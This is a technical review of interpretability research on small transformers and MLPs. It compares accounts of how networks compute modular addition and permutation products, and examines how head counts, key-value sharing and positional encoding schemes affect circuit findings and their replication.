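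Using more frequencies solves this problem too. At k = 2, the numbers 0 and 30 are next to each other on the circle, and the factor for that pair rises above 0.99. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in their Pizza network's embedding, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and to zero for pairs at certain distances. When the Clock network had only one circle, its accuracy did not depend on the distance.

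### Which settings favour which algorithm

Zhong and colleagues devised two measures to classify networks automatically. Gradient symmetricity compares a logit's response to small changes in the embedding of a with its response to small changes in the embedding of b. The two responses match in a Pizza because it averages the embeddings. They generally differ in a Clock, which multiplies them. Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct logits still vary among pairs the same distance apart. It is low in a Pizza, where distance explains most of the variation. The typical Pizza network scored 99% on gradient symmetricity and 0.17 on distance irrelevance, while the typical Clock network scored 33% and 0.85.

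The team then blended the two kinds of attention. A setting α, the "attention rate", mixes the learned attention pattern M with a matrix J of ones:

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

One-layer networks of width 128 became Pizzas at low attention rates and Clocks at high ones, with a fairly sharp transition between them. Wider networks needed a higher rate to become Clocks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the linear layers more than attention, because each attention weight remains a single number, but they did not test this explanation separately. Some networks near the boundary may combine the two methods, using a Clock on one circle and a Pizza on another.

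These results cover a minority of the trained networks. The main plots include only networks whose embeddings form nearly perfect circles, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers and 10%, 12% and 6% of those with two, three and four layers. The remaining embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and the team left their algorithms for future work. Depth thus had a large effect, mostly by producing more networks that fit neither description.

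In networks without attention, Zhong and colleagues found "radically different" results depending on whether the two input embeddings were added or concatenated (placed one after the other in a longer vector) before entering the MLP. The networks that used concatenation had much higher distance irrelevance and were less likely to be circular. Someone who read only that a study used "a one-hidden-layer MLP" might easily combine the inputs the wrong way.

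The embedding also affects how many frequencies a network learns. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, Gavin McCracken and colleagues trained MLPs with one hidden layer on one-hot inputs, in which each number has its own input unit. These networks learned every available frequency (29 for a modulus of 59). Adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduced this to a few. McCracken and colleagues do not know why, but the effect explains why earlier papers reported such different counts.

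### The case for a single algorithm

Two papers from 2025, with several authors in common, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one algorithm. For the first, McCracken and colleagues fitted waves to the neurons of MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, across many seeds, training settings and moduli. In the first layer of every architecture, most neurons received an input close to

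cos(2πfa/n + φ₁) + cos(2πfb/n + φ₂)

where n is the modulus, f the frequency, and φ₁ and φ₂ are phases that shift the waves. This is a sum of waves, whereas Nanda and colleagues had described most neurons with products of waves. Part of the difference may lie in where each team measured. McCracken and colleagues fitted the values before the ReLU and Nanda and colleagues the values after it, and a ReLU can itself create product terms from a sum.

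The proposed common algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If a whole number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors this way, but a neuron can still narrow down the answer because it is active only for a group of answers that are neighbours once the numbers are reordered according to its frequency. The groups for several frequencies overlap at the right answer.

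A small number of frequencies is sufficient. If the logits are a sum of m cosines with random frequencies, the right answer leads every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 59, this means four frequencies give at least an even chance of a lead greater than 0.4. In trained Clock, Pizza and MLP networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. But McCracken and colleagues accept that "very different pizza or clock circuits" could carry out the common algorithm.

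In the second paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the circuits match as well. They grouped first-layer neurons by frequency and looked at the shape that each group's inputs trace out over all 3,481 pairs of numbers. If the two phases in each neuron are equal, it follows algebraically that this shape is a flat disc, which is the set of midpoints in the Pizza. If the phases are independent, the shape is a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

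The team downloaded one of Zhong and colleagues' Clock networks and found a disc in it too. Two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance, as in the Pizza network. A concatenating MLP produced a torus instead.

They then trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most strongly. In both kinds of transformer, and in MLPs that add their inputs, these pairs clustered where a and b are equal, as expected if the phases match. The statistical distance between the distributions for fixed and learned attention was about 0.03, while the distance between either of these and the distribution for concatenating MLPs was 0.17 to 0.20. In a further test with 100 seeds for each architecture and depth, the first layer usually formed a disc in all the networks except the concatenating ones. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on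 Modular Addition*, a conference abstract on the same work, adds that both kinds of transformer contain both sums of waves, in the first layer, and products, in later layers and in the logits.

### What remains of the disagreement

Both teams examined the same weights, so the disc in the published Clock network is hard to dismiss. It counts against Zhong and colleagues' account, in which attention finishes adding the angles before the MLP begins. It is less of a problem for Nanda and colleagues, who attributed the multiplication to attention and the MLP together.

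However, other results from Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues show that the networks still differ. When they recomputed gradient symmetricity, the statistical distance between networks with fixed and learned attention was 0.78, which they label a "very strong difference" in their table. For distance irrelevance it was 0.21, a "moderate" difference. They nevertheless conclude that the two kinds of network are "very close to each other under all metrics". The two kinds do overlap on both measures, and neither measure classifies every network correctly, but this is a weaker claim than saying the networks are the same.

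Some first-layer neurons in the learned-attention networks also contain a product of waves, which the team did not see in the other networks. They describe attention as a weak nonlinearity that does a small part of the multiplication. The Clock, as Zhong and colleagues define it, may therefore be one end of a range that real networks only partly approach.

The experiment did not perfectly isolate the effect of attention either, because the learned-attention networks were trained with three times the learning rate and 25 times the weight decay of the fixed-attention ones. The similarities are more impressive given these mismatches, but attention may not be the only cause of the differences. The paper's setup is also unclear, since it describes the sample both as 703 networks in total and as 703 of each architecture, and gives the hidden layer 1,024 neurons in one appendix and 512 in another.

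The 2025 work corrects the claim that the two kinds of network have entirely separate mechanisms. The networks still differ at a coarser level of description, in how strongly their logits depend on the distance between the inputs. Zhong and colleagues' one-circle test shows that this difference affects which answers a damaged network gets wrong.

### How coarse a description can be

Two networks can share an algorithm in every sense discussed so far and still differ in how many neurons carry it out. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of networks with the same data and initial weights. In one network of each pair, they rescaled the training signal so that every neuron in the first hidden layer received a signal of equal size. The effective number of neurons in use, out of 256, was about 154 without rescaling and 254 with it. The researchers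 checked the frequencies and logits and found the same wave-based algorithm throughout, never the Pizza algorithm.

The absence of Pizzas fits the earlier results, since these networks concatenate their inputs. Networks that used more neurons were more robust when the team deleted neurons at random, but those that used fewer later learned subtraction about twice as fast.

The main studies of modular addition all used different setups, so agreement between them is evidence that a finding is robust, but a disagreement has many possible causes:

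| Work | Network | How it combines the inputs | Modulus | Share of pairs in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues (main network) | One-layer transformer, width 128 | Learned attention | 113 | 30% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Transformers with 1–4 layers, width 32–512 | Fixed, learned or blended attention | 59 | 80% |
| Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues | Transformers and MLPs with 1–3 layers | Fixed or learned attention, adding, concatenating | 59 | 90% |
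| He and colleagues | MLP with one hidden layer of 512 neurons | Adding | 23 | 100% in most experiments |
| Sager and colleagues | MLP with two hidden layers of 256 neurons | Concatenating | 31 | 60% |

Whether two of these networks "agree" depends on the statement in question:

| Statement about the network | Does it hold across networks? |
|---|---|
| It represents numbers as waves | Yes in almost all those analysed closely, but the non-circular ones remain unexplained |
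| It uses only a handful of frequencies | Only with a trainable embedding or more than one hidden layer |
| Its first layer forms a disc | Usually, unless it concatenates its inputs |
| Its logits depend on the distance between a and b | To a degree that varies with attention and width |
| It uses certain frequencies | No, these change with the seed |
| It uses a certain number of neurons | No, this changes with the training method |

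A replication can therefore succeed for one statement and fail for the next, and a paper that says only that its network "implements the Clock" leaves unclear which one it means. The coarsest statement is the safest to generalize but supports the fewest predictions. Someone who knows only that a network approximates the Chinese remainder theorem cannot predict which sums it will get wrong after losing a circle, or how many of its neurons can be deleted.

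Unreported choices matter more when the finding being replicated is more specific. Someone who retrained one of these networks with a different seed, type of attention or optimizer would probably still find sine and cosine waves. They would need many more details of the original setup to find the same frequencies or the same number of neurons. However, none of the disagreements about modular addition arose from an unreported choice.

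### The dispute over permutations

The integers modulo p form a group under addition. A group is a set with a suitable rule for combining any two of its elements. Another example is S₅, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Researchers have trained networks to take two rearrangements, x and y, and output the combination xy.

In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed an algorithm that generalizes the Clock. It uses representations, which assign a matrix ρ(x) to each group element x so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. In modular addition, ρ(x) is a rotation by an angle wx, where w is a frequency. According to this account, the network turns x and y into matrices, multiplies them using its ReLU neurons, and scores each candidate answer z by the trace (the sum of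 the diagonal entries) of ρ(xyz⁻¹), which is highest when z is correct. Each neuron uses a single irreducible representation, one that does not split into smaller ones.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied the same task and described something closer to a process of elimination. In this account, each neuron responds to a set of related rearrangements called a coset, such as all those that move the first object to third place. The neuron's two inputs cancel when the answer belongs to the coset. Otherwise, the neuron becomes active and favours candidates outside the coset. The combined effect of many neurons is to rule out every candidate except the right answer.

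The two explanations seemed incompatible, and the architecture could not account for the difference. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) state in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that they used the same task and architecture as both earlier papers. Each neuron in the network's single hidden layer adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y, then applies a ReLU. Wu and colleagues trained 100 such networks on S₅. All of them had both the single-representation neurons that Chughtai and colleagues reported and the coset pattern that Stander and colleagues reported.

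Each earlier team had therefore found a real property of individual neurons, but neither had fully shown how the neurons combine to produce the answer. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain how the ReLU neurons multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues' account fits many possible sets of weights, including some that would make the network perform badly.

Wu and colleagues noticed that the matrices permute a small set of vectors. For the most common representation of S₅, the set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors, and a complete circuit needs 25 neurons to cover every pair. This also explains why networks in the 2023 results learned that representation much more often than another four-dimensional one. Wu and colleagues point out that a circuit for the other representation needs at least 100 neurons.

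Wu and colleagues tested each explanation by turning it into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. If the explanation is good, the program should run faster than trying every input and still prove an accuracy close to the true one. The program based on the coset explanation proved no useful minimum for any of the 100 networks. The program based on their own explanation proved at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks, but no useful minimum for roughly half. It took 0.75 seconds on average, about a third of the 2.20 seconds needed to try every input.

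Wu and colleagues had to choose how to translate each explanation into a program, so a proof can fail even when the explanation is true. But when they inspected the networks where their own proof failed, many did depart from the explanation. For example, some circuits lacked certain pairs of vectors. These networks shared an architecture and differed in their random starting weights, so the seed can change the mechanism at this finer level even when every network has the properties the earlier teams reported.

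Ablation-style experiments had not exposed the gaps. Stander and colleagues' interventions on their networks gave results consistent with the coset explanation, but when Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which that explanation could not be true, the results also favored it. Retraining more networks would not have settled the dispute either, because each team would have kept finding the property it looked for.

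Some disagreement about the history remains after the 2024 paper. McCracken and colleagues still describe the coset work as refuting the earlier account, although Wu and colleagues found that both were partly right. McCracken and colleagues also conjecture that networks trained on any group will use cosets or approximate versions of them, but they have not tested groups between the two extremes of modular addition and permutations. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) opens with this episode to argue for checking interpretability claims more systematically.

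## The number of attention heads and the sharing of keys and values

Changing the number of attention heads usually leaves a transformer's size the same, so a paper can state a model's width, depth and parameter count without revealing how many heads it has. The number of heads determined whether a small network could solve a simplified version of the IOI task. In many newer language models, several heads share the same keys and values. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, concludes that such sharing concentrates circuits into far fewer heads. However, the study counts heads differently in the two model families it compares, and the families differ in many ways besides sharing.

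### What the head count determines

Designers usually divide a model's width equally among its heads. Each head produces one attention pattern, so a layer with more heads can read from more combinations of tokens at once. But each head then has fewer dimensions for comparing tokens and carrying information between them.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, measured this trade-off by fixing the width at 128 and varying the number of heads from 1 to 128. When the network had to work out which three of 16 bits determined each output bit, it learned quickly even with 128 heads of dimension 1. When it had to infer a rule for updating a row of cells, it learned much more slowly with 128 heads than with fewer, larger ones. The team suspects that extra heads help because each gives the network an independent chance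 to find a useful pattern, but that very small heads can't hold enough information about the rule.

In ordinary language models, the head count can have little effect on performance. *SAS* (2025) reports that, in models of width 768, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) fell from 6.08 with one head to 5.82 with 12, then gradually rose as the count increased to 96. Other designers keep the size of each head fixed, so extra heads add parameters. Even then, *Choosing the Number of Attention Heads from Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) found that models with 10 and 32 heads classified the sentiment of film reviews almost equally accurately (82.13% and 81.95%). Someone who retrains a model with the wrong number of heads may therefore not notice the mistake from its performance.

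### One head or two

In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) reduced the IOI task to sequences such as "John Mary John", after which the network must predict "Mary". There were six possible names and 60 possible sequences, and every training batch contained all 60 sequences. The networks had a width of 8 and no MLPs or normalization.

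| Network | Result |
|---|---|
| No attention layers | About 16.7% probability for each of the six names |
| One layer with one head of dimension 8 | About 50% for each of the two names in the sequence |
| One layer with two heads of dimension 4 | Perfect accuracy |
| Two layers, each with one head of dimension 8 | Solves the task |

The single head gave the first two names about equal attention and raised the logit of any name it attended to, so neither name's logit ended up clearly higher. In the two-head network, one head raised the logits of both names, while the other mostly raised the right name's logit and lowered the wrong name's. Their effects on the wrong name roughly cancelled out. The smallest successful network needed two heads in one layer, but no more parameters than the failed one-head network.

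The two-layer network used a different circuit, in which the second head relied on information from the first. When Adhikari removed the first head's output separately from the second head's queries, values and keys, accuracy fell by about 100%, 93% and 27%, respectively. Two heads solved the same task differently depending on whether they were in the same layer.

Adhikari's experiment is good evidence that head count matters, although its minimal circuits may not work for longer or more varied sentences. It provides no evidence about the effect of leaving head counts unreported, because the paper reports all of them.

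### Why heads are hard to compare

The number of heads can also change which algorithm a network learns. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gave one-layer attention networks several input-output examples from a noisy linear relationship and had them predict the output for a new input. Networks with one head averaged the example outputs, giving more weight to those whose inputs were similar to the new one. Networks with two or more heads approximated one step of gradient descent, which adjusts a linear prediction to fit the examples better.

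The extra head helps because the model can subtract one head's output from the other's. If s is the similarity between two inputs and w is a small number, softmax gives one head weights roughly proportional to 1 + ws, and a head with the opposite sign weights roughly proportional to 1 − ws. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the constant and leaves 2ws, which is linear in the similarity.

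If a network has too few heads, each head may do several jobs. When He, Pan and colleagues trained networks on somewhat more regression tasks than there were heads, individual heads handled more than one task. *Selective Induction Heads* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a task called for five heads in the second layer. Networks with fewer heads in that layer performed worse and combined information in a way the researchers could not interpret.

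Even in a model with many heads, one head can have several functions. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits heads into directions and finds that different directions in one head distinguish meanings, mark important entities and respond to the start of a sequence. A five-head circuit in one model is therefore not necessarily simpler than a ten-head circuit in another.

### Shared keys and values

In ordinary multi-head attention, every head has its own queries q, keys k and values v. The output of head i at position t is

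oᵢ(t) = Σⱼ softmaxⱼ(qᵢ(t) · kᵢ(j) / √d) vᵢ(j)

where j runs over the positions the head can read and d is the head's dimension. Grouped-query attention, or GQA, which Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) introduced in *GQA*, keeps separate queries but shares keys and values within groups of heads:

oᵢ(t) = Σⱼ softmaxⱼ(qᵢ(t) · k_g(j) / √d) v_g(j), with g = ⌊i/r⌋ and r = H/G

Here H is the number of query heads, G is the number of key-value heads, and the brackets mean rounding down. If G equals H, this is ordinary multi-head attention. If G is 1, all heads share one set of keys and values. Sharing makes text generation faster because the model has fewer stored keys and values to load for each new token.

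Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, has 12 query heads and 2 key-value heads in each layer. Counting from zero, query heads 6 to 11 all use the keys k₁ and values v₁ of key-value head 1. Setting v₁ to zero makes all six outputs zero. Setting k₁ to zero makes every attention score zero, so softmax gives each visible token the same weight in all six heads. Changing q₆ affects only head 6, but a researcher who wants to remove head 6 alone has to intervene on its output.

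Software can obscure this difference. According to the documentation page *transformer_lens.components.grouped_query_attention*, the popular interpretability library TransformerLens stores one set of key and value weights per key-value head but presents expanded copies, one for each query head. A setting in the code determines whether researchers see one key activation per key-value head or one per query head. Two teams could therefore both report changing "the key of head 6" when one had changed it for a single query head and the other for a whole group.

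### Pythia against Qwen2.5

Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use GQA. The tasks were IOI, induction on random repeated sequences, and recall of simple facts such as the capital of France. For each model, Venkatesh ablated heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to cause 80% damage to performance. Venkatesh tested factual recall twice, on the facts each model knew and on "shared" facts that all three models in the family knew.

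| Model | Heads per layer | IOI | Induction | Model's own facts | Shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 5 | More than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 16 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14 query, 2 key-value | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12 query, 2 key-value | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 query, 4 key-value | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

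At about 1.5 billion parameters, Pythia needed 22 ablations for induction and Qwen needed 6. For shared facts, Pythia needed 50 and Qwen needed 1. Pythia-160M had no measurable induction circuit, so its induction result is not very informative.

Venkatesh concludes that attention architecture predicts a circuit's concentration better than model size does. If so, large modern models may be easier to analyse than researchers assume, since many use GQA. Venkatesh also argues that GQA circuits are more stable, because changing the set of facts changed the most important head for factual recall in the two larger Pythia models but not in Qwen.

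### Does sharing explain the difference?

Part of the difference comes from how ablations are counted. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the five most important heads for IOI were heads 6 to 10 of layer 0, which all share one key-value head. As Venkatesh notes, ablating that key-value head disables its whole group. The single ablation in the table therefore removed six query heads, whereas removing only two caused the same damage in Pythia-1.4B. Removing fewer than six might be enough in Qwen, but an experiment that removes all six together can't show this.

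Qwen's six ablations for induction could have removed from 6 to 36 query heads, depending on how many fell in the same group, so it is unclear whether its circuit was smaller than Pythia's 22 heads. The gap for shared facts is still large after this correction, at 6 query heads against 50.

Venkatesh also removed all the attention heads in one layer at a time, which avoids the counting problem. On shared facts, Pythia-1.4B and 6.9B never lost more than 30% of their accuracy, but removing the heads in layer 0 made Qwen2.5-1.5B lose 97.2% of its accuracy and Qwen2.5-7B lose 92.8%. The families do seem to differ here, but sharing is not an obvious explanation, because the test disables every head in a layer whether or not the heads share keys and values.

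The order of operations within a layer might matter instead. In Pythia, attention and the MLP both read the layer's original input, while in Qwen2.5 the MLP reads the residual stream after attention has added to it. Removing attention from Qwen2.5's layer 0 therefore also disrupts the input to that layer's MLP. The study did not test this.

The families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, as Venkatesh acknowledges. Pythia completed sentences, while Qwen answered questions. Venkatesh also selected the shared facts separately for each family, so the two sets differed. This selection also weakens the claim about stability. Qwen's 230 shared facts were 70–86% of the facts that each Qwen model recalled, so switching from one set to the other changed little. Pythia's 84 shared facts were only 32% of the facts that the 1.4B model recalled and 24% of those that the 6.9B model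 recalled.

As a control, Venkatesh ablated a random head from the middle of each Qwen model and found no damage. But the largest effects in the two bigger models were in layer 0, where damage can disrupt every later layer. The same key-value head was the most important for both IOI and factual recall, which could mean that removing it harms the model in general. A better control would remove another key-value head from layer 0 and measure how well the model predicts ordinary text.

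For the smallest Qwen model, the paper's table lists one ablation for factual recall, but the text gives both one and eight. If the table is right, the "phase transition" that Venkatesh describes between 0.5B and 1.5B appears only in where the important heads are, not in the number of ablations. The paper also reports the same remaining accuracy, 1.7%, for Qwen2.5-1.5B after removing one key-value head and after removing all of layer 0.

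Baherwani and colleagues found some independent evidence that Pythia spreads tasks over several heads. They copied attention patterns from a checkpoint that could do a task into an earlier one that couldn't, and copying more heads restored more of the ability. But they did not study any GQA models.

### A matched experiment

To isolate the effect of sharing, researchers could train models with 16, 4 or 1 key-value heads, keeping the data, tokenizer, depth, width and number of query heads (16) the same. They would need to train each version with several random seeds, because chance affects when, and sometimes whether, a model learns a task. Fewer key-value heads also mean fewer parameters, so a second set of models should make up the difference with larger MLPs.

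This is feasible at the size of Venkatesh's middle pair. *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling* (2025) reports results for 1.2-billion-parameter models with different numbers of query and key-value heads. Adding query heads reduced prediction error more than adding the same number of key-value heads, which is another reason to report how many of each a model has.

The researchers would then give every model the same prompts and ablate single query heads, groups of four query heads and whole layers, with controls from the same layer. If sharing keys and values concentrates circuits, models with fewer key-value heads should fail after losing fewer single query heads. If they fail after fewer losses only when the researchers count key-value heads, the apparent concentration comes from the choice of unit.

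A test that would take less compute is to convert an existing model so that groups of heads share keys and values. Ainslie and colleagues averaged the key and value matrices within each group of heads, then continued training for 5% of the original number of steps. Their largest converted model, with eight groups, scored an average of 47.1 across several language tasks, compared with 47.2 for the original. Researchers could look for the same circuit in the converted model and in an unconverted copy given the same extra training.

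This would show how sharing changes an existing circuit, but not how it affects how a new one forms. The researchers would also have to report which heads they merged. In one comparison in *Align Attention Heads Before Merging Them* (2024), merging neighbouring heads gave an average benchmark score of 68.4, while grouping heads by the similarity of their keys gave 67.3.

### Latent attention

Multi-head latent attention also saves memory but shares information differently. In the version that DeepSeek (2024) describes for DeepSeek-V3, the model compresses each token's attention input h into a short vector c, called the latent, and calculates the keys and values of each head i from it:

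c = W_D h

kᵢ = [W_K,ᵢ c ; RoPE(W_R h)]

vᵢ = W_V,ᵢ c

The semicolon joins two vectors into one, and RoPE rotates the second part of the key according to the token's position. All heads share that second part, but each head has its own matrices for its value and the rest of its key. A researcher can therefore ablate one head's value without affecting the others, which is impossible for heads in the same GQA group. Changing the latent, however, can disturb every head in the layer.

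The design could also let researchers study a circuit in a new way, by patching two parts of each attention score separately. As *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) explains, each score is the sum of one product from the latent and another from the shared part of the key. But fast implementations combine some of the matrices and never calculate each head's full keys and values, so researchers may need to calculate these themselves. The mechanism's name also doesn't fully describe a model's attention, since Kimi-K3 keeps the two-part layout but applies no positional encoding to either part.

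In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) looked for familiar circuits in a 24-layer latent-attention model with 114 million parameters. They found five induction heads, all in layer 12. They hypothesize that the shared latent causes induction heads to gather in one layer, in contrast to ordinary multi-head models, but they trained only one model and had no multi-head model for comparison. Gathering in one layer is not unique to latent attention, since Olsson and colleagues had already found that induction heads form in the last layer of small attention-only models, and mostly in the second-to-last layer of five- and six-layer models with MLPs.

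They also report that the latent preserves content but discards position. In layer 12, a simple classifier identified which of 16 position ranges a token came from with 21.7% accuracy. Chance is 6.25%, so some positional information remains, although they describe the result as barely above chance. Their equations give each head its own rotated key, whereas DeepSeek's heads share one. Anyone retraining the model would need to check the released code to see which design it uses.

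Attention designs now change so often that researchers can infer little about them from the name of a model family. According to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen models have moved from multi-head attention to GQA, and then to designs that combine full attention with recurrent layers, which keep a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens. To replicate a finding about "a Qwen model", a researcher needs to know the exact version before deciding what to count as a head.

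## How the model represents position

Models with different positional schemes often contain attention heads that do the same job using different weights. The clearest example is the previous-token head, the first half of the induction mechanism. The scheme can also affect how soon a circuit forms in training, how far into a text the circuit keeps working, and whether a model retrieves items by their position in a list or by their content. All the studies below report their scheme, so none of them shows that leaving it out has caused a replication to fail.

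### How position enters the attention score

The four common schemes differ in how they change the attention score between a query at position i and a key at the same or an earlier position j, and *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) gives the formulas for three of them:

| Scheme | Score before softmax |
|---|---|
| No positional encoding (NoPE) | qᵢ · kⱼ / √d |
| Learned absolute embeddings | qᵢ · kⱼ / √d, with qᵢ = W_Q(eᵢ + pᵢ) and kⱼ = W_K(eⱼ + pⱼ) |
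| ALiBi | qᵢ · kⱼ / √d − m(i − j) |
| RoPE | qᵢ · R^(j−i) kⱼ / √d |

Here d is the head's dimension, e is a token's embedding and p is a learned vector for the token's position. The formula for learned embeddings describes the first layer, and later layers read position from the residual stream. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deconstructing Positional Information* that multiplying out this formula gives four products: content with content, position with position, and two that combine content with position. A head can learn to rely on any of them.

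ALiBi subtracts a penalty that grows with distance. Each head has its own slope m, which the designer sets and training never changes.

RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The matrix R stands for these rotations. Because the query and the key both turn, only the distance between them affects the score. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, give the speed of pair n, in radians per token, as

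gₙ = θ^(−2(n−1)/d)

where θ is the rotary base, 10,000 by default. The first pair turns by 1 radian per token and the last by only about 1/10,000.

### Building a previous-token head

With learned embeddings, a head can find the previous token by matching position vectors. Suppose these vectors are nearly orthogonal, and the key matrix turns each one into the vector for the next position. The key at position 6 then contains p₇, which matches the query at position 7. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, write this matrix as a sum over positions:

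W_K = Σ pₜ pₜ₋₁ᵀ

The head needs a separate link for every pair of neighbouring positions.

Under RoPE, one rule works at every position. Barbero and colleagues' construction has three steps:

1. Give every token the same key, so that content makes no difference.
2. Use the same vector as the query, but turn it back by one token's worth of rotation.
3. Let RoPE rotate both. The query at position i now lines up exactly with the key at position i − 1.

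The score for a token r places back is then proportional to the sum of cos(gₙ(r − 1)) over the pairs, which is highest at r = 1. If the head used only the fastest pair, the previous token would score 1 and the current token 0.54, but a token seven places back would score 0.96 because the pair has almost completed a full circle. In a head of dimension 128, the next pair turns by 0.87 radians per token, and averaging the two pairs lowers the score of the token seven places back to 0.71. Extra frequencies lower the scores of wrong positions that almost match, as they do in the Clock networks. Larger queries and keys focus attention further on the previous token.

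ALiBi favours nearby tokens, but the nearest token is the current one, which has no penalty. A previous-token head therefore needs weights that give each token a low attention score with itself, for example by pointing its key away from its own query. The previous token then has the smallest remaining penalty, and its share of attention depends on the slope. In a long text, it gets about 39% with a slope of 0.5 and about 86% with a slope of 2. This simple version fails when the same token occurs twice in a row, because the head then suppresses both copies.

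Without positional encoding (NoPE), a first-layer head's attention scores depend only on content, so two copies of the same token get the same score. Barbero and colleagues use repeated tokens to prove that a single NoPE head cannot learn the previous-token pattern. Later layers can overcome this limit because the mask hides future tokens. If a head spreads its attention evenly, the first token gets a weight of 1/t at position t, and later components can compute the position from that weight.

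Wang and Sato state that three layers are enough for induction without positional encoding (NoPE). This fits the argument above, in which one layer recovers position and two carry out the usual mechanism. Their result is that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. There is also a general proof that NoPE models can recover position, but Barbero and colleagues doubt that it matters much in practice, because it relies on a theorem about what networks can approximate in principle.

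### Previous-token heads in trained models

Real RoPE models have learned something close to the three-step construction. In the first layer of Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues found a previous-token head that relies mostly on the fastest pairs. Most of the model's heads favour the slowest pairs, whose angles barely change with distance. Barbero and colleagues suspect these pairs carry information about meaning.

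In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied heads that attend a fixed number of tokens back in Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Before rotation, the queries or the keys of these heads were almost the same for every token, as in the construction. The heads mostly kept their pattern on random tokens, so they do not depend on the meaning of the text. However, a head needed to place an average of only 10% of its attention on the relevant token to be included.

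The three models produce these near-identical vectors in different ways, at least in the first layer. In Gemma and Llama, the token embeddings point partly in a common direction, which the query and key matrices pick out. Qwen adds bias terms to its queries and keys, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that these are large enough to outweigh the differences between tokens (although one sentence in the paper gives the sizes the other way round). Anyone rebuilding Qwen from a description that mentioned RoPE but not the biases would have to produce the same attention pattern with other weights.

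### A trace of the scheme in the weights

Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, tested whether the positional scheme leaves a recognisable trace in pretrained models. Leaving RoPE's rotations aside, a head's query and key matrices combine into one matrix M, so that the score is xᵢᵀMxⱼ. If M is symmetric, swapping the two tokens leaves the score unchanged. If it is not, M may also rotate vectors, in which case some of its eigenvalues λ have an imaginary part. Li measured how rotational each head is by

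D = Σ|Im λ| / Σ|λ|

and then ranked the five strongest previous-token heads in each model against all its other heads.

| Model | Positional scheme | Median percentile of D, top five previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Learned absolute | 21 |
| OPT-1.3B | Learned absolute | 23 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned absolute | 14 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | 26 |
| Pythia-410m | RoPE on 25% of dimensions | 89 |
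| Pythia-1.4B | RoPE on 25% of dimensions | 85 |
| Llama 3 8B | RoPE on all dimensions | 79 |

The strongest previous-token heads were rotational in all three RoPE models and in none of the other four. There are 35 ways to choose three models out of seven, so the probability of this split by chance is 1/35, or 0.029. This is the lowest p-value that any comparison of these seven models could have given.

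The sample is still small, with one ALiBi model and two RoPE models from the same family. Head dimension is unlikely to explain the result, since GPT-2, OPT and Pythia-410m all use 64. But the result depends on looking at the strongest heads. When Li instead correlated D with previous-token attention across all heads, controlling for a simpler measure of asymmetry, the correlation was 0.35 in both OPT and Pythia-410m.

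The term "rotational" also needs care, because random matrices are already rotational, with a D of about 0.61. Previous-token heads in the Pythia models stay near that value, while the median head falls to between 0.40 and 0.45 during training. The contrast therefore arises largely because the other heads become less rotational. In checkpoints of two Pythia models, attention to the previous token rose from 0.37 at step 512 to 0.95 at step 1,000. A related measure of rotation, based on RoPE's angles, rose over the same interval. Li could not predict from the earlier weights which head would become a previous-token head.

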